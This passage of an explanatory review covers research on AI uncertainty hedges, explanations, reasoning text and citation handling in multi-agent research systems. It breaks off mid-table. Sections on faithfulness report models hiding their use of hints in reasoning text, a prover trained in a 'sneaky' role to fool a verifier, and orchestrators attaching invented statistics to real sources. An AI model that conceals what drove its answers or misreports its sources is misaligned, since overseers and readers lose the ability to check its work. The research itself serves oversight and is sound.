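The last version used a signal that could be available in a real product. The researchers had the model divide its confidence among all the available pieces, and added a hedge whenever that confidence was spread widely enough. This worked much less well. Hedges appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones, so 69 percent of hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64 percent of all moves. A hedge was therefore almost no help in identifying wrong moves. Acceptance of right moves fell from 87 to 49 percent when they were hedged.

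The choice of moves was part of the problem. Across all 554 recorded placements with a known correct answer, the model's stated confidence in its chosen piece was moderately informative. It was higher for a right placement than for a wrong one about 65 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. On the harder moves chosen for the human study, the figure was exactly 50 percent.

Tests on newer models suggest that the weakness is not limited to GPT-4.1. The researchers replayed the tasks with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and all three models became less certain when instructions were vague. But when the board contained several similar pieces, errors rose sharply while stated uncertainty hardly changed. For GPT-4.1, the researchers traced this to the model's belief shifting to a single wrong lookalike instead of spreading across the candidates. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5 percent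 of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent and GPT-5 on 16.7 percent.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, and fewer right ones

A warning can reduce over-reliance without increasing the number of correct decisions. The table applies the acceptance rates from the puzzle study to a hypothetical 1,000 moves, of which 360 are right and 640 wrong. The first pair of columns is for the description alone, and the second is for the description with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty.

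| | No hedges: accepted | No hedges: not accepted | With hedges: accepted | With hedges: not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 right moves | 283 | 77 | 216 | 144 |
| 640 wrong moves | 365 | 275 | 321 | 319 |

The hedges keep people from accepting 44 wrong moves, but also from accepting 67 right ones. Good decisions, meaning right moves accepted and wrong ones not accepted, fall from 558 (283 + 275) to 535 (216 + 319). Counting only over-reliance would miss this decline.

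The difference between these two versions was not statistically significant, so the study shows only that a poor signal can fail to help and might do harm. The harm would be greater with a more accurate system, because the hedges would lead people to reject more right moves. If 800 of the 1,000 moves were right and people accepted them at the same rates as in the study, good decisions would fall from 715 without the hedges to 580 with them. The hedges would raise the total only if fewer than about 27 percent of moves were right. These figures are a rough guide, because people would probably be more willing to accept moves from a better partner.

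Counting good decisions also treats accepting a wrong move and passing over a right one as equally bad. In the 1,000-move example, the hedges would be worth having if accepting a wrong move did more than about one and a half times as much harm as passing over a right one (67 divided by 44). For a drug dose, the ratio may be far higher. Many participants who didn't accept a move would also have asked for an explanation or given a clearer instruction, and if they then accepted a right move, the only loss would be some time.

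### Warnings beside citations

Hedged wording might be more useful if it led people to check the evidence instead of just making them doubt the answer. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) tested this in a small pilot presented in November 2025. Six people answered unfamiliar trivia questions with the help of a chatbot, whose answers were correct half the time. The answers came with or without "I'm not sure", and with a link that either supported the answer or was unrelated to it.

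People opened the source for 70 percent of answers with a hedge and 30 percent of answers without one. This is the most promising result in the pilot, given how rarely people open sources in ordinary use. After opening a source, they accepted the answer 58 percent of the time when the source supported it and 16 percent of the time when it did not.

The effect on overall acceptance was much smaller. The hedge reduced acceptance from 63 to 57 percent for answers with a supporting link and from 60 to 50 percent for those with an unrelated link. Sohn and colleagues conclude that the hedge mainly discourages people from accepting badly sourced answers. But each group had only 60 answers, so the drops amount to four and six answers. The conclusion rests on a difference of two answers, and the paper reports no significance tests.

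The figures also seem inconsistent. They imply that when people had not opened the link, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated link but only about 62 percent of those with a supporting link. It is hard to see how they could have told the two apart. The paper reports acceptance by whether the link matched, not by whether the answer was correct, so it cannot show whether people made better decisions. The increase in checking deserves a larger test, preferably one in which people have other demands on their time.

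### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A system can say that it does not know instead of giving people a doubtful answer to judge. Current models vary widely in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals to answer. This is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have said it did not know.

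On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two lowest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both at 50 percent on their highest effort settings. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported higher rates for OpenAI's next release, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 percent, although Astra had gained five points on the Intelligence Index, which measures overall ability.

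The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50 percent does not mean that half of its answers are wrong. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and had a rate of 11 percent. Out of 100 questions, it would therefore answer about 5 wrongly and decline or only partly answer 37. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions, so a person using it instead of Gemini 4 Carbon would get about 7 more right answers and about 12 more wrong ones.

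The extra right answers are worth having if the reader can tell them from the wrong ones or check them easily. In the puzzle study, participants who saw only the original messages accepted 78 percent of wrong moves. For readers like them, a model that responds "I don't know" more often may be safer.

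## Do explanations help the reader or the model?

A confidence score shows the physician how far to trust the dizziness figure but gives no reason. An explanation gives a reason, in words that both people and models can use. People use "explanation" for three kinds of text, and who benefits from each depends largely on when the model writes it.

A justification explains to the reader why an answer is right. The model writes it with or after the answer. For example, a model might tell a physician, "About 12 percent. In the trial, 24 of 200 older patients reported dizziness." The physician reads the second sentence when deciding whether to accept the figure.

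A model writes its reasoning text, or chain of thought, before the answer. This text mainly helps the model, which builds on it as it continues. People often see only a shortened version. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary instead of the original text.

Agents also write plans and summaries of their changes. Before starting on the 500 case reports, an agent may write a plan that a person can approve and the agent can consult later. In the morning it may leave a summary such as "excluded 14 reports that gave no age". Both the person reviewing the work and any agent that takes over read this summary.

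### Justifications for right and wrong answers

The clearest evidence on justifications comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They preregistered their experiment by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. Each of 308 US adults answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, after seeing a fictional AI model's response to each. The model was right half the time, and its responses came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

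| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column is the average of the published accuracy figures for right and wrong AI answers. People accepted so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

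Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after being asked why a given answer was correct, and participants rated the quality of its justifications almost the same for right answers (5.52 on a 7-point scale) as for wrong ones (5.51). Explanations also reduced curiosity. When a right answer came without sources, adding an explanation lowered the share of people with a follow-up question from 71 to 28 percent.

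Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is better than many citations AI systems supply.

In the removal test's terms, the explanation had an H of about 3 points without sources and about -1 point with them, and either could be chance. The result also depends on how often the AI is right. If it had been right 80 percent of the time, the same acceptance rates would have given 58 percent correct final answers with neither explanation nor sources, 66 percent with an explanation, 65 percent with sources and 69 percent with both. Explanations would then look quite helpful, but people who accepted every answer without reading anything would have scored 80 percent.

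Three of the twelve explanations written for wrong answers did expose the error, because their details contradicted the answer. One response affirmed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put the two populations at about 213 million and 430 million, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83 percent of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

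### Explanations that make checking cheaper

The Brazil example fits the argument of *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's recommendation. An explanation that helps in this way lowers c, the effort of checking, in the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to confirm this. If the AI also draws its path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker. A faulty path doesn't prove that no way out exists, however.

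The same type of explanation can make one answer easy to check and leave another as uncertain as before. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from one highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. But when an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that led to that label, those words do little to help the reader check it, because the rest of the review may be damning.

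Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three a recommendation with a confidence score worked too, so the explanation may have added nothing. Fok and Weld classified the results after they were known, so the near-perfect split is weaker evidence than it seems.

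In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by experimentally varying how hard it was to check the AI's answer. Their study is one of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table, so it isn't independent support, but it assigned displays to participants at random. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall.

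Highlighting the path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), which took the most effort to solve alone. It made no clear difference in the small mazes, as the researchers had predicted, or in the medium ones, where they had expected an improvement. Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than highlighting did, and about as much as no explanation. They contained the same information as the highlighted path but were much harder to compare with the maze.

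In a further test, the display turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. Such a display would rarely help in practice because software that can detect the illegal step could reject the answer without a person checking it.

Mazes suit the theory unusually well because everyone knows what a valid path looks like, but work on more realistic tasks is at least compatible with it. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that experts did better at inspection tasks when heatmaps showed them where to look, even though a heatmap doesn't prove that there is a fault.

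### Averages across many experiments

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

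The same researchers returned to the question in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. It covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and this time the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues report no link between explanations and a smaller gap.

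The newer result may reflect better explanations. Many earlier explanations listed the factors that most influenced a prediction, whereas a language model can write out an argument. But persuasion could produce the same pattern. If explanations simply lead people to accept more of the AI's output, people will improve whenever the AI is better than they are, as in the hypothetical 80 percent case above, but they will still do worse than the AI alone.

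The experiments being compared also differ in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarises an earlier meta-analysis of 89 experiments, by Sargent and colleagues, in which making systems more transparent improved error rates and speed but may also have increased over-reliance when the model was wrong.

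### Showing people the reasoning text

Reasoning text might help people more than a polished justification, because it can include false starts and doubts. Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high-school graduates. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each row of the table covers 25 participants.

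| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Justification written afterwards | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people accepted 54 percent of wrong answers both with the full reasoning text and without it. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text makes people accept more answers regardless of whether they are right. The result for the later justification fits that conclusion better, but the rise was only 4 points. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of less than about 13 points could easily be chance. The 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments is also within that range, but it would be the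 most useful result in the table if a larger experiment confirmed it.

People judged the AI's answers less accurately when they said the reasoning text had helped them understand how it reached those answers. In those cases, they accepted 87 percent of answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they said the text had not helped, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly. Perhaps the text was more confused when the model was wrong, and readers took the confusion as a warning. If so, a summary that tidies up the reasoning could remove that warning.

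### Why reasoning text can change the answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far. If the model writes "24 of 200 patients, and 24 divided by 200 is 0.12" before answering, it can use that result in its answer. Without that text, it would have to do the whole calculation internally before writing the first token of the answer. Reasoning text therefore gives the model extra steps of computation and a place to store intermediate results.

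Reasoning and justification differ in whether the model writes them before or after its answer. Given a question x and reasoning text r, the model draws its answer a from P(a | x, r), so a different r can lead to a different a. It then draws a justification j from P(j | x, a). Deleting j would not change the answer already written, so the justification's A for that answer is exactly zero.

A justification is of no use to a model that has finished its answer, but it becomes input like any other if an agent keeps it in its working text and reads it before choosing the next action. The same is true if another model uses it to criticise and revise the answer.

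Reasoning that a model writes before its answer does not necessarily determine that answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research by Esakkiraja and colleagues in which models settled on answers before generating any reasoning, so the reasoning worked like a justification. Reasoning text can also be useful without making sense to people. Palod and colleagues cite experiments in which models produced correct answers after intermediate text with no evident meaning.

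### Does the text reflect what determined the answer?

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the question, such as "I think the answer is Option A". If the model switches to A, they check whether its text mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the text has left out something that influenced the answer.

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues ran this test on two open models with about 14 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The text credited the hint in 45 to 76 percent of the cases where the answer changed, depending on the model and question set. Other results vary even more. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models revealed their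 use of hints in only 1 to 20 percent of cases, and a 2026 study by Young in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across 12 open models.

Some of this variation comes from the models, and Young found that training methods predicted faithfulness better than size did. Some probably comes from the measurements. Sivakumaran and colleagues searched the text for certain words, which can miss an acknowledgement in unusual wording or count a passing mention as an acknowledgement. A high score also doesn't show that the model disclosed influences other than the one tested.

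Two further tests measure how much the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The first cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already answers correctly after the first fifth of the reasoning, the rest contributed little. The second inserts a mistake partway through and lets the model continue. If the final answer doesn't change, the model may not have relied on that reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake.

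How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation makes the answer easy to check. The physician can confirm that 24 of 200 is 12 percent and look up both numbers in the trial, even if the model took the figure from a news article. But someone who wants to know whether an agent relied on the manufacturer's leaflet needs a faithful account. Many readers assume they already have one. When Kim and colleagues interviewed 16 people before their experiment, nine took ChatGPT's explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers.

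### What legibility costs in accuracy

Developers can train a model to write reasoning that is easier to follow, but the training may make the model less accurate. In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

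The researchers then trained the model against a verifier, a much smaller model that learned to predict whether a solution was correct. In a "helpful" role, the larger model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. In a "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that got the same rating, which made the verifier harder to fool. After several rounds, the model was considerably more accurate than at the start, and contractors could judge its helpful solutions about as well as those it wrote before any of this training.

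But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, at 60 percent compared with 80 percent, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. This gap is called the "legibility tax". The sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to judge as training went on, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of their study may have been flawed.

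Sivakumaran and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy when they trained for faithfulness. They cut off a model's reasoning at 25, 50 and 75 percent of its length, gave each part to other models to complete, and rewarded the first model when the others reached the same answer. On average across four sets of questions, the training made the models credit hints about 4 percentage points more often but lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3 and 2.2 points for Phi-4.

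Adding separate training on the final answers alone, without changing the reward for the reasoning, removed this loss. The two models became 1.8 and 1.5 points more accurate than the originals and credited hints about 2.5 points more often. However, training only for correct answers would have made them about 1.0 and 1.6 points more accurate still.

Kim and Lee give the best reason not to treat the loss of accuracy from making answers checkable as fixed. They argue that it arises because one model has to find the answer and present it in a checkable form at the same time. They trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right, and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and its reward for a convincing solution was higher when that answer was right and lower when it was wrong. The solver scored 57.0 percent on a test of school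 mathematics, and the translated solutions scored 56.9 percent.

These results come from a small and now very old model, Llama 2, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Their comparison also favors the new method. Their version of the single-model approach scored only 22.3 percent, which they suggest may be partly because the model could not reason before writing its proof. Even so, the experiment shows that making solutions easier to check need not reduce the accuracy of the answers, if the developer is willing to run a second model.

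The translator writes its justification after the solver has answered, so the text cannot improve the answer. Kim and Lee call the justification faithful as long as it reaches the same result. Separating the two tasks may therefore avoid the loss of accuracy without revealing how the solver worked. For many purposes this is a good compromise. If an agent reports that it "excluded 14 reports that gave no age" and lists them, a reviewer can check the claim by opening those reports, whatever led the agent to exclude them.

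## Where do agent systems omit, hide or postpone these components?

The page a person sees can differ from the text the model reads. Software turns the model's output into a page with links and footnotes, and selects which parts of a search result or a tool's reply reach the model. A link to the trial may therefore reach only the physician or only the agent. In a long task, the system may also drop the link when moving from one step to the next, or add it only at the end.

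### Citations as data beside the text

Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, as it stood in November 2026, describes a citation feature for developers who build on its Claude models. The developer sends one or more documents along with a question. Software splits each document into sentences, the smallest units Claude can cite, though Claude can also cite several consecutive sentences together. Developers who prefer other units, such as list entries, can divide the document themselves.

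The answer comes back in blocks of text, each of which can include a list of citations. For a plain text document, each citation includes the quoted passage and its character positions. For a PDF, it gives page numbers instead of positions. In Anthropic's plain text example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The citation for the grass runs from position 0 to 20 and the one for the sky from 20 to 36. A program can use these positions to highlight the exact sentence, so readers don't have to do the kind of search that some academics in the study described earlier couldn't complete.

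Claude writes a pointer in an internal format rather than the quotation itself, and software converts the pointer into the quoted text and its location. The quotation should therefore match the document word for word, although it may not support the claim. Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output tokens, or as input tokens if the developer sends it back later in the conversation.

Anthropic's citations feature is harder to use when the output is meant for other programs. Developers often ask a model to answer in JSON, a format with named fields that software can read reliably, but the documentation warns that a prompt asking only for JSON may yield few or no citations. The request still succeeds, so an agent that passes on its results as JSON can lose citations without the developer noticing. Anthropic's workaround is to ask the model for one line per field, such as "dizziness_rate: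 12%", and have the developer's own code turn the lines into structured data and attach the citations. The code also has to check that every field has a value and a citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither.

The same documentation lists citations as "Not supported" in Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own infrastructure. It doesn't give a reason, so the label alone doesn't show that Anthropic considers citations useless to agents. Developers can still use citations in agents they build on Anthropic's standard interface, and agents without the feature can write ordinary links.

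Other companies' default settings also affect whether citations appear. xAI, which makes the Grok models, turns in-text links on by default in one interface and off in another. According to Palantir's *Citations*, the company's agents cite documents by default but don't cite the output of tools or functions unless someone prompts them to. With that default, an agent that relies mostly on tools leaves more of its work uncited.

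### Fields for people and fields for the model

The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, lets developers mark whether content is for the person, the model or both. They do this with an optional "audience" label, which can include "user", "assistant" (the model) or both. One example in the specification is an image labelled for the user only. The label is advisory, so the program that receives the image can use it to decide how to use or display the image, but the image may still reach the model. The same set of labels can record when someone last modified a document, a small piece of provenance that could be useful to people or models.

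OpenAI's software kit for building apps inside ChatGPT more strictly separates what the model receives from what the app's interface receives. OpenAI's *Reference* describes three fields that a tool can return. Two of them, "structuredContent" and "content", go to both the model and the interface. The third, "_meta", goes only to the interface, and the model can't see it. Suppose a tool returned the 12 percent figure in "content" and the link to the trial in "_meta". The physician would see a footnote, but the model would have only the figure. If the physician then asked who had funded the trial, the model would have to search for the trial again.

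These fields make such a separation possible, but they don't show that developers usually put citations there. The search example in OpenAI's reference, by contrast, returns each document's title and web address in a field the model can read, since a model generally needs that information to cite a source. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* also asks developers to supply addresses that users can open for any source the model should cite.

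Even when a person and an agent both receive a citation, its form may differ. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* describes a method in which the model writes a short marker that identifies a source and, if the developer wants, the relevant lines. The developer's software extracts and validates the markers before the user sees the answer. If the software removes the markers before passing the text to a second agent, that agent receives a claim without a source. If it leaves them in, the second agent also needs the list that matches them to sources.

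Sometimes the system has a full record that people can't see. Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of deep research agents in *Carnot*. These agents search many sources and then write a long report. An analyst who asks for the main complaints about a product may receive a polished paragraph with no way to tell which documents the agent retrieved or whether it filtered out important ones. Their system shows each step in an interactive notebook, where the analyst can inspect the intermediate data and change the instructions.

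### Adding citations after the research

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes a system that postpones citations until the research is done. A lead agent plans the research and creates subagents that search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to continue. Once it has enough information, the system passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the report to work out where citations belong.

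Anthropic also published example prompts for such a system. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*, the lead agent must leave out all citations because another agent will add them. The citation agent may not change anything else in the report, even a single space. According to its prompt, its output will be compared with the original and rejected if the text differs.

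This rule keeps a well-supported sentence from changing when the citation agent adds a link. But if the agent finds no support for a sentence, it can't correct the claim or ask for another search, so it can only leave the sentence uncited. The citations can help the reader, but they come too late to improve the report.

Citations added afterwards can also hide a claim's history. In the earlier example, the dizziness figure came through a news article, but the link led to the trial.

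The agents in this design still have source information during the research, though they may not use it well. The subagents' prompt includes instructions to watch for signs of a poor source, such as marketing language or cherry-picked data, and to report their concerns along with the facts. The system leaves only the matching of sources to sentences until the end.

Anthropic may have changed the design since 2025. Its help page *Use research on Claude* (June 2026) still promises "easy-to-check citations", but a system could provide those with or without a separate citation agent.

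NVIDIA's AI-Q, an open-source research system, also numbers citations only after the research, but it records sources from the start. According to NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, software logs every source that the search tools return. When the report is finished, the software removes any citation that doesn't match a log entry and records the reason. This should catch invented links, but not real links that fail to support the claim.

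### One claim from search to report

A claim may pass through several agents before any final citation step, and each agent shortens or combines what it receives. Some of this loss of detail is deliberate. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that a subagent is valuable mainly for what it keeps out of the lead agent's context, the text the lead agent works with. Details about sources also take up space there.

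The table shows the invented dizziness figure at four stages. Source 3 is the trial report, and source 7 is a study of an older drug.

| Stage | With the source intact | How the link can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search | "Of 200 participants aged 65 or over, 24 reported dizziness", with the trial's web address | The extract omits "aged 65 or over", so the figure seems to apply to everyone |
| Notes | "About 12% of older patients report dizziness [3]" | The agent leaves out the [3] |
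| Summary | "About 12% of older patients report dizziness, twice as many as with the older drug [3, 7]" | The agent keeps only the [7] |
| Report | The same sentence, with links to both studies | The agent links to an internal note, or writes 21% and keeps the link to the trial |

If a citation marker such as [3] is lost from an agent's notes, later agents have to search for the source again to restore it. An agent that accurately copies the cited figure from those notes will still produce an uncited claim, so a reader can't tell from the final report alone which stage lost the citation.

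Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August, developed a way to find out. They judge each agent only against the material it received, and assume that this material was correct. For each sentence an agent writes, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) looks for supporting passages in the agent's input. It then checks for four kinds of mistake in order:

1. The input doesn't fully support the sentence. This is a hallucination.
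2. The input supports the sentence, but only with the help of passages that have no citation.
3. The cited passages support the sentence, but the sentence itself has no citation.
4. The sentence has citations, but they leave out a source it needs.

The method traces a faulty sentence in the final report by first checking the agent that wrote the report. If that agent handled the sentence correctly, the method checks the agents that supplied the supporting passages, and continues backward until it finds a mistake or reaches an original document.

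The judge model's label matched the human label on 76 percent of a 50-sentence sample. That is accurate enough to show large differences between stages, but its label for any single sentence is much less reliable.

### Where the mistakes start

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to the top three systems on an open-source leaderboard for deep research in May 2026: AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each one, a searcher condenses what it finds on the web, a researcher writes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The systems worked on 20 research questions. The table shows the share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake at each stage, followed by two measures of the final reports.

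| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Planner's outline | 22.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Citation recall of final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final-report errors blamed on orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

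Agents made few mistakes when they copied or summarised one page at a time. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarises each page separately, made mistakes in 0.9 percent of sentences, compared with 62.0 percent for AI-Q's searcher, which combines all the pages found by a search. The model seems to matter too. TrajectoryKit also summarises single pages, but it runs a much smaller model than the other systems use for their orchestrators, and it made mistakes in 14.9 percent of sentences.

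The systems also made different kinds of errors in their final reports. About 70 percent of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation mistakes, and the rest were hallucinations. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99 percent were citation mistakes. Some of its reports cited the internal numbers of notes instead of the sources behind them, so readers couldn't check those claims even though the system once had the sources. TrajectoryKit's errors were worse, because 95 percent were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it.

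Hirsch and colleagues think these differences come more from the strength of the models than from how the systems divide the work, which is similar in all three. They didn't test this by running one system with different models, so it remains a plausible guess.

The tracing works backwards and stops at the first mistake it finds, so the orchestrator gets the blame whenever it and an earlier agent both mishandled the same claim. The 84.7 percent for AI-Q therefore doesn't mean that the earlier stages were mostly sound. Its researcher made mistakes in 70.8 percent of the sentences sampled, some of which never reached the report.

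The researchers then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher agent's notes with the original extracts from the pages those notes cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
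| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The gains in recall are about 5 points, but each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so they could be due to chance. The evidence that using extracts improves precision is somewhat stronger. If the gains are real, AI-Q was losing links it could have kept with almost no extra effort.

The quality score hardly changed, so A appears to be about zero, meaning that better source tracking made the reports easier to check without making the agent better at its task. But the score may be a poor measure of success, because TrajectoryKit, whose citations supported only 7.1 percent of its claims, scored about as well as MS-Agent. A developer who mainly wants a high score has little reason to preserve the links.

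### Keeping the source throughout

Agents can divide work without losing sources, and some systems keep sources attached from the beginning. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), the agents that read documents attach a source identifier to each extract. Other agents combine the extracts into short reports, and a final agent writes the full report with citations and a reference list, while separate software tracks the sources. Nous Research's *Grounded Citations* describes a tool that numbers each web page when the agent adds it to a ledger, then uses the ledger to produce the references. LangChain's *How agents can use filesystems for context engineering* recommends that subagents save their findings in files instead of only reporting back to the main agent. The main agent can then consult the original findings, including any links, without holding them all in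 its context.

Endex, which sells an autonomous agent to financial firms, also credits citations with better results. In a customer testimonial included in Anthropic's (2025) announcement of its citation feature, Endex's chief executive, Tarun Amasa, said the feature had cut "source hallucinations and formatting issues" from 10 percent to zero, increased references per response by 20 percent, and improved accuracy in complex, multi-stage research.

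This is weak evidence against the idea that citations help only people, because it comes from a satisfied customer quoted in a product announcement. The testimonial omits how many responses Endex examined and who judged them. Endex had previously used elaborate prompts to get references, so it compared two ways of producing citations, not an agent with citations against one without. The fall from 10 percent to zero also combines invented sources with formatting faults, and formatting faults would become rarer simply because software now produces the references. The gain in accuracy would be better evidence that citations help the agent itself, but Amasa gave no figure for it.

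## Do agents judge evidence by where it came from?

An agent may misjudge how reliable its sources are even if it still has them at the end of a task. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gives the example of Veramoor, an invented town. Every page the agent finds gives the town's founding year as 1204, but the citations lead from page to page and end at an anonymous forum post whose author was guessing. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, answered that the date was "widely documented", while Claude Opus answered that it traced back to a single anonymous guess.

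Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that 1204 is the right year start at 1 to 10, and that an official record is five times as likely to give 1204 if it is the true year as if it isn't. Two records that clerks made independently multiply the odds by 5 × 5 = 25, which makes 1204 about 71 percent likely. A guess that only doubles the odds makes it about 17 percent likely. Four pages that copied the guess don't change this, because they would give 1204 whether or not the guess was right. An agent that mistakes all five pages for independent guesses doubles the odds five times, multiplying them by 32, and arrives at about 76 percent, so it trusts one guess more than two official records.

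A source that copies a claim can still add evidence if its author also checked the claim elsewhere. Independence alone doesn't establish a claim, since two people can guess independently.

### Weak origins in LaunderBench

Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 cases like Veramoor, on 20 subjects ranging from battles to alloys. In each case the model receives five short web pages, marked to show which page cites which. All of them depend on one weak origin, such as a forum guess, an unsourced wiki edit or a piece of satire mistaken for fact. In one case, four reference sites give the melting point of "Karneth bronze" as 924 °C, all citing a hobbyist who melted scrap in a garage and never got a clean thermometer reading. Ninety-six of the cases also have a control, in which at least two independent primary records support the same claim. The researchers invented every town, alloy and person so that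 models could not answer from memory.

The model had to answer a question and state how well established the answer was. A judge model then decided whether the answer presented the claim as established fact, which counts as a failure if the claim's origin is weak. Two stronger judges agreed with about 98 percent of these decisions. The table also includes a second test, in which only the links between pages changed.

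| Model | Weak origin: presented as established | Control: presented as established | Links only, one shared origin | Links only, two independent origins |
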